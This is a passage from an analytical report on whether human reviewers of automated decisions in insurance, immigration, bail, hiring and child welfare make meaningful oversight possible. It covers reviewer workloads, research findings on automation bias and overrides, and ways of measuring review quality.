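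Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that in some similar cases insurers have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiff's claim at all, which patients find hard to disprove. California's SB 1120 now requires the clinician who denies care to consider the patient's medical history. Batch signatures like those ProPublica described would not satisfy this requirement, but a patient would still need evidence of how the doctor reached the decision.

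### No way to correct the record

After the Home Office introduced Helios, a new watchlist system, on 2 October 2024, UK border staff could see that a record was wrong but had no working way to get it changed. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Helios users could not amend records themselves and had to report mistakes to whoever owned the original data.

The Home Office had no dedicated way to report errors, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). Staff also had instructions to leave personal information out of error reports. This may have been meant to protect privacy, but it made it almost impossible to identify whose record needed correcting.

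In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records. The Home Office acknowledged that other staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how. It introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, a year after the launch. The ICO reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026 because the failings could have led officers to wrongly detain people for extra checks.

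Helios is a watchlist, not a scoring tool, but a deployer could make the same mistake with any automated decision system. If reviewers can reject an output but cannot correct the data behind it, the next reviewer may get the same wrong output about the same person. An organisation that counts only completed corrections might also take a fall in that number as a sign of better data when staff have lost the means to make corrections.

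### One reviewer's day

Suppose a reviewer has 420 minutes to deal with 100 cases, and the system's output is wrong in ten of them. Reading a case takes four minutes, and overriding the output requires a form that takes another 15. These figures are invented, and the example generously assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the cases they read.

Reading all 100 cases takes 400 of the reviewer's 420 minutes. The remaining 20 are enough for one override, so the reviewer has to approve nine other outputs they know are wrong. Reading every case and correcting all ten errors would take 550 minutes, over two hours more than the reviewer has.

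The reviewer could correct more errors by reading fewer cases. If they approve 25 cases unread, reading the other 75 takes 300 minutes and leaves time for eight overrides. Those 75 cases contain seven or eight errors on average, so the reviewer can usually correct them all. A manager who checked only whether reviewers had opened every file would prefer a reviewer who read all 100 cases and corrected one error. The law partly supports that preference, because the 25 people whose cases nobody read have received solely automated decisions.

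| Arrangement | Cases read | Errors corrected | Result for the remaining cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15-minute form; reviewer reads everything | 100 | 1 | Nine known errors take effect |
| 15-minute form; reviewer approves 25 unread | 75 | 7 or 8 | Two or three unseen errors take effect |
| Two-minute form | 100 | 10 | No errors remain |
| Quota of 75 cases | 75 | 7 or 8 | Another reviewer must take 25 cases |
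| Outputs wait until someone has read them | 75 | 7 or 8 | 25 people wait until the next day |
| Batch approval at 1.2 seconds a case | 0 | 0 | Ten errors take effect after two minutes' work |

After reading the cases, the reviewer has 20 minutes left to explain decisions on the form. The organisation could allow two minutes for each of the ten overrides, or 12 seconds for every case, which is enough to pick a reason from a list. The second option takes no more time overall and requires the same work for agreeing as for disagreeing, though reviewers may simply pick the first reason on the list. Writing a one-minute explanation for every case would bring the total to 500 minutes.

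Lowering the quota to 75 cases a day gives the reviewer time to read everything and correct the errors they find, but the organisation needs a third more reviewers. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the 130 extra minutes needed to correct all ten errors cost $130. That is about $14 for each of the nine additional corrections, which is little if an error costs someone a month's benefit. An organisation that bears none of that loss may still decide not to pay.

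An organisation needs a default for cases that nobody has read when time runs out. If the outputs take effect anyway, the wrong ones harm the people they concern. If the cases wait, the backlog grows by 25 a day, even though most of the outputs were right. Waiting does little harm if the output is a recommendation to investigate someone, but can do a lot if it decides a payment the person needs. The organisation could also decide unread cases in the person's favour and bear the cost itself, as Cigna did when it paid for the nerve test without review.

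Suppose the organisation replaces the form with a supervisor's approval for each override. If ten reviewers each bring ten overrides a day and each approval takes five minutes, the supervisor needs 500 minutes, or more than eight hours a day. The supervisor can then approve overrides without looking at them, which adds delay but no scrutiny, or let the team know to bring fewer. Some managers in the Polish employment offices went further and forbade overrides. Requiring approval makes more sense for rare overrides with serious consequences, such as releasing a large payment.

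Four minutes per case is more than some real and experimental workloads allow. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI system, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses, which is a sensible use of limited time. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which probably did not contain most of the mistakes. The workshops explored what overseers need from a screen and did not measure how many errors participants caught.

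### When low disagreement looks like accuracy

In the first row of the table, the reviewer overrides 1% of the outputs although 10% are wrong. A manager who saw only the override rate could conclude that the system is right 99% of the time and that four minutes of reading is a waste. If the manager then halved the reading time and doubled the caseload, the reviewer would still have only 20 minutes for overrides but twice as many errors to correct. The override rate would fall to 0.5%, making the system look even more accurate.

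For the same reason, the low override rate in the overworked Polish employment offices is poor evidence that the algorithm there sorted people correctly.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term to mean describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look better than it is. They suggest asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. A deployer whose reviewer corrects one error in ten could truthfully answer that the reviewer has an effect, without mentioning the nine errors left uncorrected.

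### Deliberate discouragement or a side effect

An organisation can unintentionally make it harder for reviewers to disagree with an automated decision. For example, one person might add a mandatory field to help the developers while another raises the caseload to clear a backlog, neither knowing about the other's change. An organisation can also do it deliberately because overrides cost it money. The affected person gets the same result either way, and an innocent motive does not make the human involvement more meaningful under data protection law.

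Motive affects what will fix the problem. An organisation that had not noticed that the form discourages overrides may drop it once shown the figures. One that wanted fewer overrides might drop the form but start requiring a supervisor's approval. The screen alone rarely reveals the motive, but other evidence can help.

| Evidence | More consistent with a side effect | More consistent with deliberate discouragement |
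| --- | --- | --- |
| Which overrides take extra work | All of them | Only those that cost the organisation money |
| What managers measure | Cases finished | How often reviewers follow the output |
| What happens to the reasons | Developers use them to correct the system | Managers use them only to question reviewers |
| Planning documents | No mention of the effect on reviewers | A forecast of fewer overrides and the money saved |
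| Response to complaints | The organisation removes the obstacle | The organisation keeps it or adds another |

None of these signs proves that an organisation means to discourage disagreement. A bank might, out of ordinary caution, require more paperwork when a loan officer approves someone against the score, because a bad loan loses more money than a missed customer. A target for finished cases can unintentionally discourage overrides as much as a target for agreement does, but the effect is no longer accidental once a manager has seen it and kept the target.

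The problem with Helios looks unintended. The Home Office had no obvious reason to want inaccurate records, and its staff kept trying to correct them. But the department took a year to introduce even a temporary reporting system, which suggests that fixing the problem was not a high priority.

If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna seems to have deliberately left out individual review. Muney called such review an "administrative hassle", and a former executive said that the team had thought the plan might fall into a legal grey area and sent it to the company's lawyers, who approved it. Cigna may have expected doctors to disagree too rarely, or over too little money, to justify opening the files, so this does not show that it set out to stop them from disagreeing. The documents and testimony in the lawsuits could show whether anyone estimated how many denials a proper review would have reversed.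 If someone did, and Cigna treated those reversals as a cost to avoid, the evidence that it deliberately discouraged disagreement would be much stronger.

IPIC is harder to classify because little about it is public. It would help to know how often officials reject recommendations, how many cases they must handle in a day and whether anyone uses their explanations to improve the rules. The Home Office has withheld parts of the user guides, saying migrants could use details of how it prioritises cases to avoid enforcement. That is a plausible reason to keep the criteria secret, but it is hard to see how a migrant could exploit the overall rejection rate or the length of an official's explanation.

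## What studies show about human reviewers

A 15-minute override form does the most harm if reviewers would otherwise have caught the system's mistakes. Researchers have studied whether reviewers catch them, using experiments and records of real work. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants to different versions of a task by chance, so they can attribute a clear difference in results to the version. But participants rarely have a caseload, a manager or much to lose. Records from courts and offices show people working under real pressure, although it is harder to tell what caused their decisions.

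### Catching errors and bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, using 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play job and loan applicants. These applicants added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the person they picked had done well.

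Some professionals chose without AI, and others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system ignored both characteristics. The professionals followed the two systems equally, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

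Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women, while the generic system turned it into a preference for men. Neither system reduced the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one.

The professionals did not automatically follow the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An AI that people mostly ignore can therefore still change which group comes out ahead. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI, but this is weak evidence about real hiring, because the systems had learned from the same 528 applicants they were grading.

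In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that regulators should assess the human and the algorithm together. Removing gender from a system may not reduce the gap between men and women if the person using the system is biased, and can even widen the gap.

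Earlier American experiments had raised similar doubts. Green and Chen asked crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that, with a risk score, participants were more likely to predict a higher risk for black defendants. It also cites a study that found no effect of race on such judgements. The experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reproduced one of the earlier measures of racial bias in how people respond to a score.

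Green concludes from a review of this research that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, but that people usually depart from it in the wrong cases. The review also reports that London police officers using live facial recognition on the job judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were, although they did not have to follow it.

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scored these calls from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn away those with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some scores, partly because database searches wrongly returned zeros.

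De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This evidence from real decisions is encouraging but limited. Many of the errors were small, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have shown, whether or not it was accurate about the child.

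Hotline staff also seem to have corrected some of the tool's bias. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the same hotline by Cheng and colleagues, which found a 9% gap between the rates at which staff referred Black and white children for investigation, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly widen or narrow racial disparities. These findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared the staff with the algorithm, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the staff before and after they had it.

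The hotline staff may have done better than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment because they had more information. They had heard what the caller said and could look through the county's records, so they had a way to spot a wrong score. The professionals saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic system used, so they had no way to notice something it had missed. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways, but it fits a finding about radiologists described below.

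### Real decisions with and without a score

The largest recent field experiment found that experienced staff were hard to sway. Lee and colleagues worked with a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission, using the same method but slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

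Admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two models chosen at random. On average, applicants were not admitted more often when officers saw the higher of their two possible scores, even when the models disagreed substantially. This suggests that officers did not rely heavily on the scores.

This method can separate agreement with a score from reliance on it. The "draws strongly" test in SCHUFA leaves courts to make that distinction without any method. The method also avoids an ethical problem, because the researchers did not knowingly give anyone a score from a worse model.

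The result is good for applicants who would otherwise have lost a place because of an arbitrary modelling choice. The benefit to the university is less clear, since officers who ignore an arbitrary difference between scores may also ignore a useful one. The experiment measured whether decisions changed, not whether they were right, and Lee and colleagues point out that admissions decisions have no single correct answer. Officers were also free to disagree with the score, which did not recommend a decision, and no applicant advanced or was eliminated because of it alone.

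Lee and colleagues also review studies of scores in criminal courts, where the effects vary:

- In a randomised trial, Imai and colleagues found that giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.
- In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. Judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear.
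- In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

Human discretion reduced a racial gap at the Allegheny hotline but increased one in Kentucky, so a rule that simply adds discretion does not guarantee either result.

Albright, an economist, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the results are consistent with judges facing less liability for mistakes when they follow the recommendation.

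This is some of the best evidence for the fourth premise, that disagreeing with the machine can put a reviewer at a greater disadvantage than agreeing. A recommendation can create this disadvantage by itself, even without a badly designed form or a manager who discourages overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe the same mechanism in a formal model, where a decision-maker treats the recommendation as a default and is worse off for departing from it. The model shows how this could distort decisions but does not establish how often it happens.

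The contrast with the admissions officers may be due to the kind of output people received. A bail recommendation is for a specific decision, so it is clear when someone departs from it. A score of 7 out of 10 doesn't specify whether to admit or reject an applicant, so it is hard to say afterwards whether the officer went against it.

### Extra work for disagreeing

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that directly tested whether extra work discourages disagreement. The researchers gave 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong.

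Half the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the others also had to find and type in the right one. The analysis covered only the last seven tables, four of which contained an error.

Participants who had the extra work of supplying the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other group, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

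That supports the claim that effort discourages disagreement, but it complicates the claim that this makes decisions worse. The effect was small, but disagreeing only required typing one number, and participants had just ten tables to check and no backlog. Beck and colleagues suggest that the effect could grow during a longer task, and ask whether loan officers would behave similarly if rejecting an AI recommendation required more documentation. They suggest having one group judge whether outputs are correct and a second group correct the ones flagged by the first. Reviewers in the first group would then have the same amount of work whichever answer they gave.

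Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than those who weren't offered it. The prize may have been too small or too hard to win. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, so participants do not seem to have formed a lasting impression of the AI.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Researchers can't assign scepticism at random, so something else about these people might explain the result, and fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their attitudes. Still, the result suggests that an employer who staffs a review team with enthusiasts for the system may be choosing worse reviewers.

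The kind of error mattered far more than any of these differences. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. They were crowdworkers without specialist knowledge, which a better form would not have given them. This supports the competence requirement in the AI Act and most of the regulators' definitions more clearly than a general lesson on automation bias would.

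### Adding a human, and deciding first

Sele and Chugunova summarise an experiment in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* that tested what happens when people can adjust an algorithm's answer instead of having to accept it. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get help from a statistical model or from other people's estimates, and the researchers made sure that both sources gave almost identical estimates.

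Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer unchanged. When they could adjust the answer, they chose the algorithm seven percentage points more often and were more confident, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to make smaller changes when they did.

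Human review makes people more willing to use a system, which is valuable if the system is good, but it may also reassure them about a bad system without fixing it. The participants had only a short profile of each pupil and no expertise in predicting test results, so an experienced teacher who knew the pupils might have made better adjustments.

Another way to change the task is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests for some decisions. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design meant to make people think before they accept a recommendation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes such designs as an attempt to reduce overreliance. The reasoning is plausible, because a reviewer who has already written "approve" will at least notice when the machine recommends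 refusal. Answering first takes longer, though, and a reviewer might defend a hasty answer against a better one from the machine.

A less expensive option is to give advice only in some cases. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, participants who were shown a risk score only in selected cases made predictions with smaller racial disparities than the algorithm's. This was true both for people wrongly predicted to be a risk and for those wrongly predicted to be safe.

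The studies in Green's review found that explanations of a system's output, which regulators often recommend, did not help people make better use of predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. Making a model more transparent reduced people's ability to spot its errors. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. These studies date from 2022 or earlier, and explanations have since changed. People affected by a decision may also need an explanation to contest it, whether or not it helps the reviewer.

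### Whether overrides improve decisions

The studies so far mostly test whether reviewers notice mistakes. It matters more to the affected person whether decisions improve when a reviewer overrides the system. The most detailed evidence on this comes from bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

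A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more of them reoffend, so a simple comparison of outcomes would be unfair. The study therefore held the release rate constant. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, it compared how many of them reoffended with how many would have reoffended among the 80 the algorithm ranked as safest.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The study could estimate this because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how all defendants below that score would behave if released.

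On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. They did not override it more often than the weaker judges, or for defendants who looked different on paper. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. They became much more likely to detain low-risk people after a hearing in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience,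 but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar pattern among hiring managers. *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) covers 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, much like the tool in the ICO's case study, and managers could hire whoever they wanted. With the test in place, 445 managers made 91,000 hires.

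The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. It measured success by how long hires stayed, because half left within about 99 days and the companies had to pay to train replacements. Hires stayed 6–7% less time under managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher.

To test whether those managers were making the best of a weak group of applicants, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and who were hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. The difference between passed-over greens and yellows hired as exceptions was only 4%, and that estimate was uncertain. The study also found no sign that the exceptions were more productive.

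This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, because the companies did not assign discretion at random and the researchers could not see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely.

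Angelova and colleagues review examples from medicine on both sides. Most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not fit. AI predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

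### The case for discouraging overrides

The bail and hiring studies support an objection to much of the criticism of override forms and approval requirements. If most overrides make decisions worse, an organisation that discourages them may make its decisions more accurate, whatever its motives.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that extra work reduces both helpful and harmful disagreement with a system's outputs. In an invented example, reviewers override 100 outputs, making 60 decisions worse and 40 better. If a long form halves both kinds of override, there are 30 fewer bad overrides and 20 fewer good ones, so ten more people get the right decision. Opposing the form on grounds of accuracy therefore requires evidence that most of the overrides it prevents would have been good ones.

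The objection is strong where a system does one narrow task well and its results are easy to check. Bail decisions in this city come close, because judges were legally supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. Elsewhere, accuracy may leave out much of what matters, and an algorithm can score higher than a reviewer on the measure its designers chose while the reviewer pursues an aim that the measure doesn't capture. A sentencing judge, for example, may weigh several aims, and a company that keeps workers longer has not necessarily treated applicants fairly.

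Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a system handles unusual cases. A benefits system may be right about nearly everyone and still have no field for recording that a claimant's kitchen has flooded. In the example above, the form leads to wrong decisions for 20 people who would otherwise have received correct ones, and they may well be the people whose circumstances the system could not record. An organisation cannot make up for those errors by pointing out that it now decides 30 other people's cases correctly.

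Leaving discretion only with the best reviewers is difficult in practice. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which ones beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will be right everywhere, because the effect depends on the skill of the people involved. They suggest training judges to focus on the most useful information that the algorithm lacks. Making overrides equally difficult for every judge does not improve their judgement, and it burdens skilled judges as much as careless ones.

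A system can be more accurate than its reviewers overall and still be unfair if it makes most of its mistakes about one group. Discouraging overrides might have widened the racial gap in Allegheny but narrowed it in Kentucky, which is a stronger reason to check who benefits from overrides than to support them in general.

The right to be heard does not depend on accuracy. Someone may reasonably want to put their case to a person who can act on it, even if the result is the same. Green cites the view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual questions. Ji argues that research on oversight focuses too much on the professional, and should also ask whether the affected person can understand, question and reshape the decision.

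The bail study is weak evidence against that right because the judges heard little from defendants. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. The study therefore shows how well judges override a score when they work from paperwork, but it can't show how well they would do so after listening to the defendant.

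The objection is right that more overrides are not always better, but it does not justify a design whose owner has never measured what the overrides achieve. As far as the public record shows, the organisations described earlier have never measured this. An organisation that discourages overrides for the sake of accuracy should be able to say how often its reviewers were wrong when they disagreed with the system.

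### Which designs have causal evidence

The table separates designs that researchers have compared with an alternative from those that rest mainly on reasoning.

| Design | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers must correct each error they flag | Randomised experiment with crowdworkers | Fewer corrections, both right and wrong; no clear change in accuracy |
| Bonus for accuracy | Same experiment | No effect from a small prize |
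| Reviewers can adjust the output | Experiment with students | More use of the algorithm, less accurate predictions |
| Reviewers see a recommendation or grade | Experiment with professionals; natural experiment with bail judges | Decisions shift towards it |
| Reviewers see a score with no recommended decision | Field experiment in admissions, comparing two scores | Little effect from which score they saw |
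| Reviewers see an explanation | Earlier experiments | Little benefit, and sometimes more trust in wrong outputs |
| Supervisors approve some overrides | Real hotline, with no comparison group | Staff still resisted wrong scores |
| Reviewers decide before seeing the output | Mainly reasoning and laboratory research | Uncertain in real offices |
| Caseload limits, protection from reprisal, equal paperwork for agreeing | Mainly reasoning | Not tested in the studies above |

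Several studies show that recommendations influence people, so an organisation that wants an independent judgement has a strong case for hiding the recommendation from the reviewer. But evidence that a design changes behaviour does not always show that it improves decisions. Whether an independent judgement is better depends on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who has only the same information as the machine may add little except their own bias.

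Workplace measures have had the least direct testing. Researchers can change a screen for a few thousand crowdworkers in a week, but to test protection from reprisal they would need an employer willing to protect some reviewers and not others. The lack of trials is a poor reason to reject such measures. It is clear without a trial that a doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and laboratory research already links time pressure to overreliance.

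Most of the systems in these studies produced a score, a grade or a short recommendation. Reviewing several fluent paragraphs from a language model in favour of a refusal is a different task. The text may contain more to check, but it may also supply reasons that reviewers would otherwise have to think of themselves.

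## How an organisation can show that review is real

A deployer may have to convince a regulator, a court or a customer that its human review is real, and it will usually start with documents. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records about a system, such as risk assessments and staff manuals, from records that come from the system, such as logs of what its users did. The logs show what happened, which can differ widely from what the manuals require. The hiring manager in the ICO's study, for example, was trained to review every candidate but did not.

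### What each record proves

| Record | What it can prove | What it only asserts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role description | Someone has the job and, on paper, the authority | The person can use that authority |
| Training record | Who attended and what the course covered | They can now spot a wrong output |
| Case log | Who opened which file, for how long, and the result | They read the file and thought about it |
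| Impact assessment | The organisation had considered the risks by a certain date | The safeguards it lists work |
| Supplier contract | The deployer has a right to logs, error rates or notice of changes | The deployer uses that right |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside auditor checked how the organisation manages AI | Reviewers of a particular system catch its errors |
| Public register entry | The organisation has committed itself to a public account | The account is accurate |

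The case log is the most useful of these, but it is better evidence that a review did not happen than that one did. Nobody can have read a long file that was open for two seconds, but a reviewer who had it open for ten minutes may have studied it or been away from the desk. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer appears to be in control but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. They warn that a recorded review may be weak evidence that the organisation could have stopped a harmful decision.

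Staff can also manipulate records. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of information to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. The participants came from an online panel and described record-keeping in general, so the survey shows that this happens but not how often reviewers do it. An automatic log that neither reviewers nor their managers can edit is harder to manipulate than a form, but it cannot capture the reviewer's reasons, which someone has to type in.

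Engineers have proposed many tools for keeping more elaborate records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of these tools, which include audit logs and bundles of compliance evidence. Many of the studies described a design or prototype, but fewer tested it in realistic use, and the tools rarely connected their technical records to human accountability.

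A deployer that buys its system may depend on the supplier for even a basic log. The deployer can use the contract to require a log, error rates, and notice of updates that might introduce mistakes its reviewers have not seen before. An auditor should then ask the deployer for the supplier's latest error figures, because the clause is of little use if the deployer has never requested them.

Some of an organisation's documents are more useful to people challenging its review process than to the organisation itself. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about the Home Office's immigration tools and, according to its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, attached an impact assessment, a training guide and the manuals for caseworkers and managers. Such manuals can prove that the Home Office told officials to explain why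 they rejected a tool's recommendation but not why they accepted one, though they can't prove that officials review cases carefully.

### What the public register shows

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has produced the most accessible published examples. A senior official in each public body is responsible for the accuracy of its entries. However, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) points out that nobody formally reviews the entries and that leaving a tool off the register has no formal consequences.

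DWP's entry for its advances model gives no figures for how well reviewers decide, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether they correctly reject fraudulent requests or turn away honest claimants.

DWP publishes error rates for some tools. Its *Urgent Journal Messages* covers software that flags urgent messages from Universal Credit claimants. In 2024 the software's precision was 15.3% and its recall (sensitivity) was 79.7%. About 85 of every 100 flagged messages were not urgent, and the software missed about one urgent message in five. DWP says low precision is expected because urgent messages are rare. A message counts as urgent if support staff had flagged it, so these figures measure how well the software reproduces the staff's decisions, including any mistakes.

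### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Its controls cover areas such as roles, impact assessments and supplier relationships, according to *LAAF* (2026). Certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with an audit each year (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026).

The auditor assesses the organisation's processes, and *CEDAR-42001* (2026) stresses that this is different from evaluating an AI system itself. A bank could therefore hold a valid certificate and have a well-documented review procedure while its loan officers approve everything. A certified organisation does not automatically comply with the AI Act either, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The related standard ISO/IEC 42005 covers the effects of an individual system, but *Global AI Governance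 Overview* (2025) notes that organisations cannot be certified to it.

A certificate would be better evidence that review is real if the organisation's own procedures required regular tests of its reviewers. The auditor could then ask for the results each year and report a failure if there were none.

### Three rates

None of these records shows whether review improves decisions. To find out, an organisation needs to know which outputs were wrong, and then calculate three rates:

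- The *override rate* is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes.
- The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- The *false-override rate* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. Two reviewers, A and B, each see all 1,000 decisions and override 50.

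| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 45% | 5% |
| False-override rate | 0.6% | 5% |
| Errors left | 60 | 140 |

Reviewer A removes 40% of the errors, while Reviewer B leaves more errors than there would be without review. Reviewer B changes 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, as expected from someone picking 50 cases at random. Both reviewers have the same override rate, so a manager who saw only that rate could not tell them apart.

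Psychologists measure this ability to tell right from wrong outputs with an index called *d′* ("d-prime"). Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply it to people who check automated work. In the terms used here,

*d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate)*,

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Reviewer A's *d′* is about 2.4 and Reviewer B's is zero. The index separates skill from willingness to override, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate without any skill.

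Whether a skilled reviewer improves decisions also depends on how often the system is wrong. If a better system made only 10 errors in 1,000 and Reviewer A's rates stayed the same, A would correct four or five errors and spoil five or six right outputs. At those rates, A improves decisions only if the system is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. An organisation that upgrades its software therefore needs to check whether its reviewers still help. If wrongly refusing a benefit does much more harm than wrongly paying one, it should also count the two kinds of error separately.

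*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion is too strong for a small caseload. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who has seen 50 cases has a 61% chance of having seen no errors. After 500 cases the chance is below 1%, and the comparison becomes convincing.

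The rates can also mislead if reviewers see only some outputs. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on their competence. If the software passes only 40 of its 100 wrong outputs to Reviewer A, who corrects 45% of them, 82 errors remain. The reviewer's detection rate is still 45%, but the rate for the whole process is 18%.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

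An organisation can look for natural errors by having experts re-examine past decisions, but this is slow. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the experts have to check about 6,000 decisions to find 60 errors.

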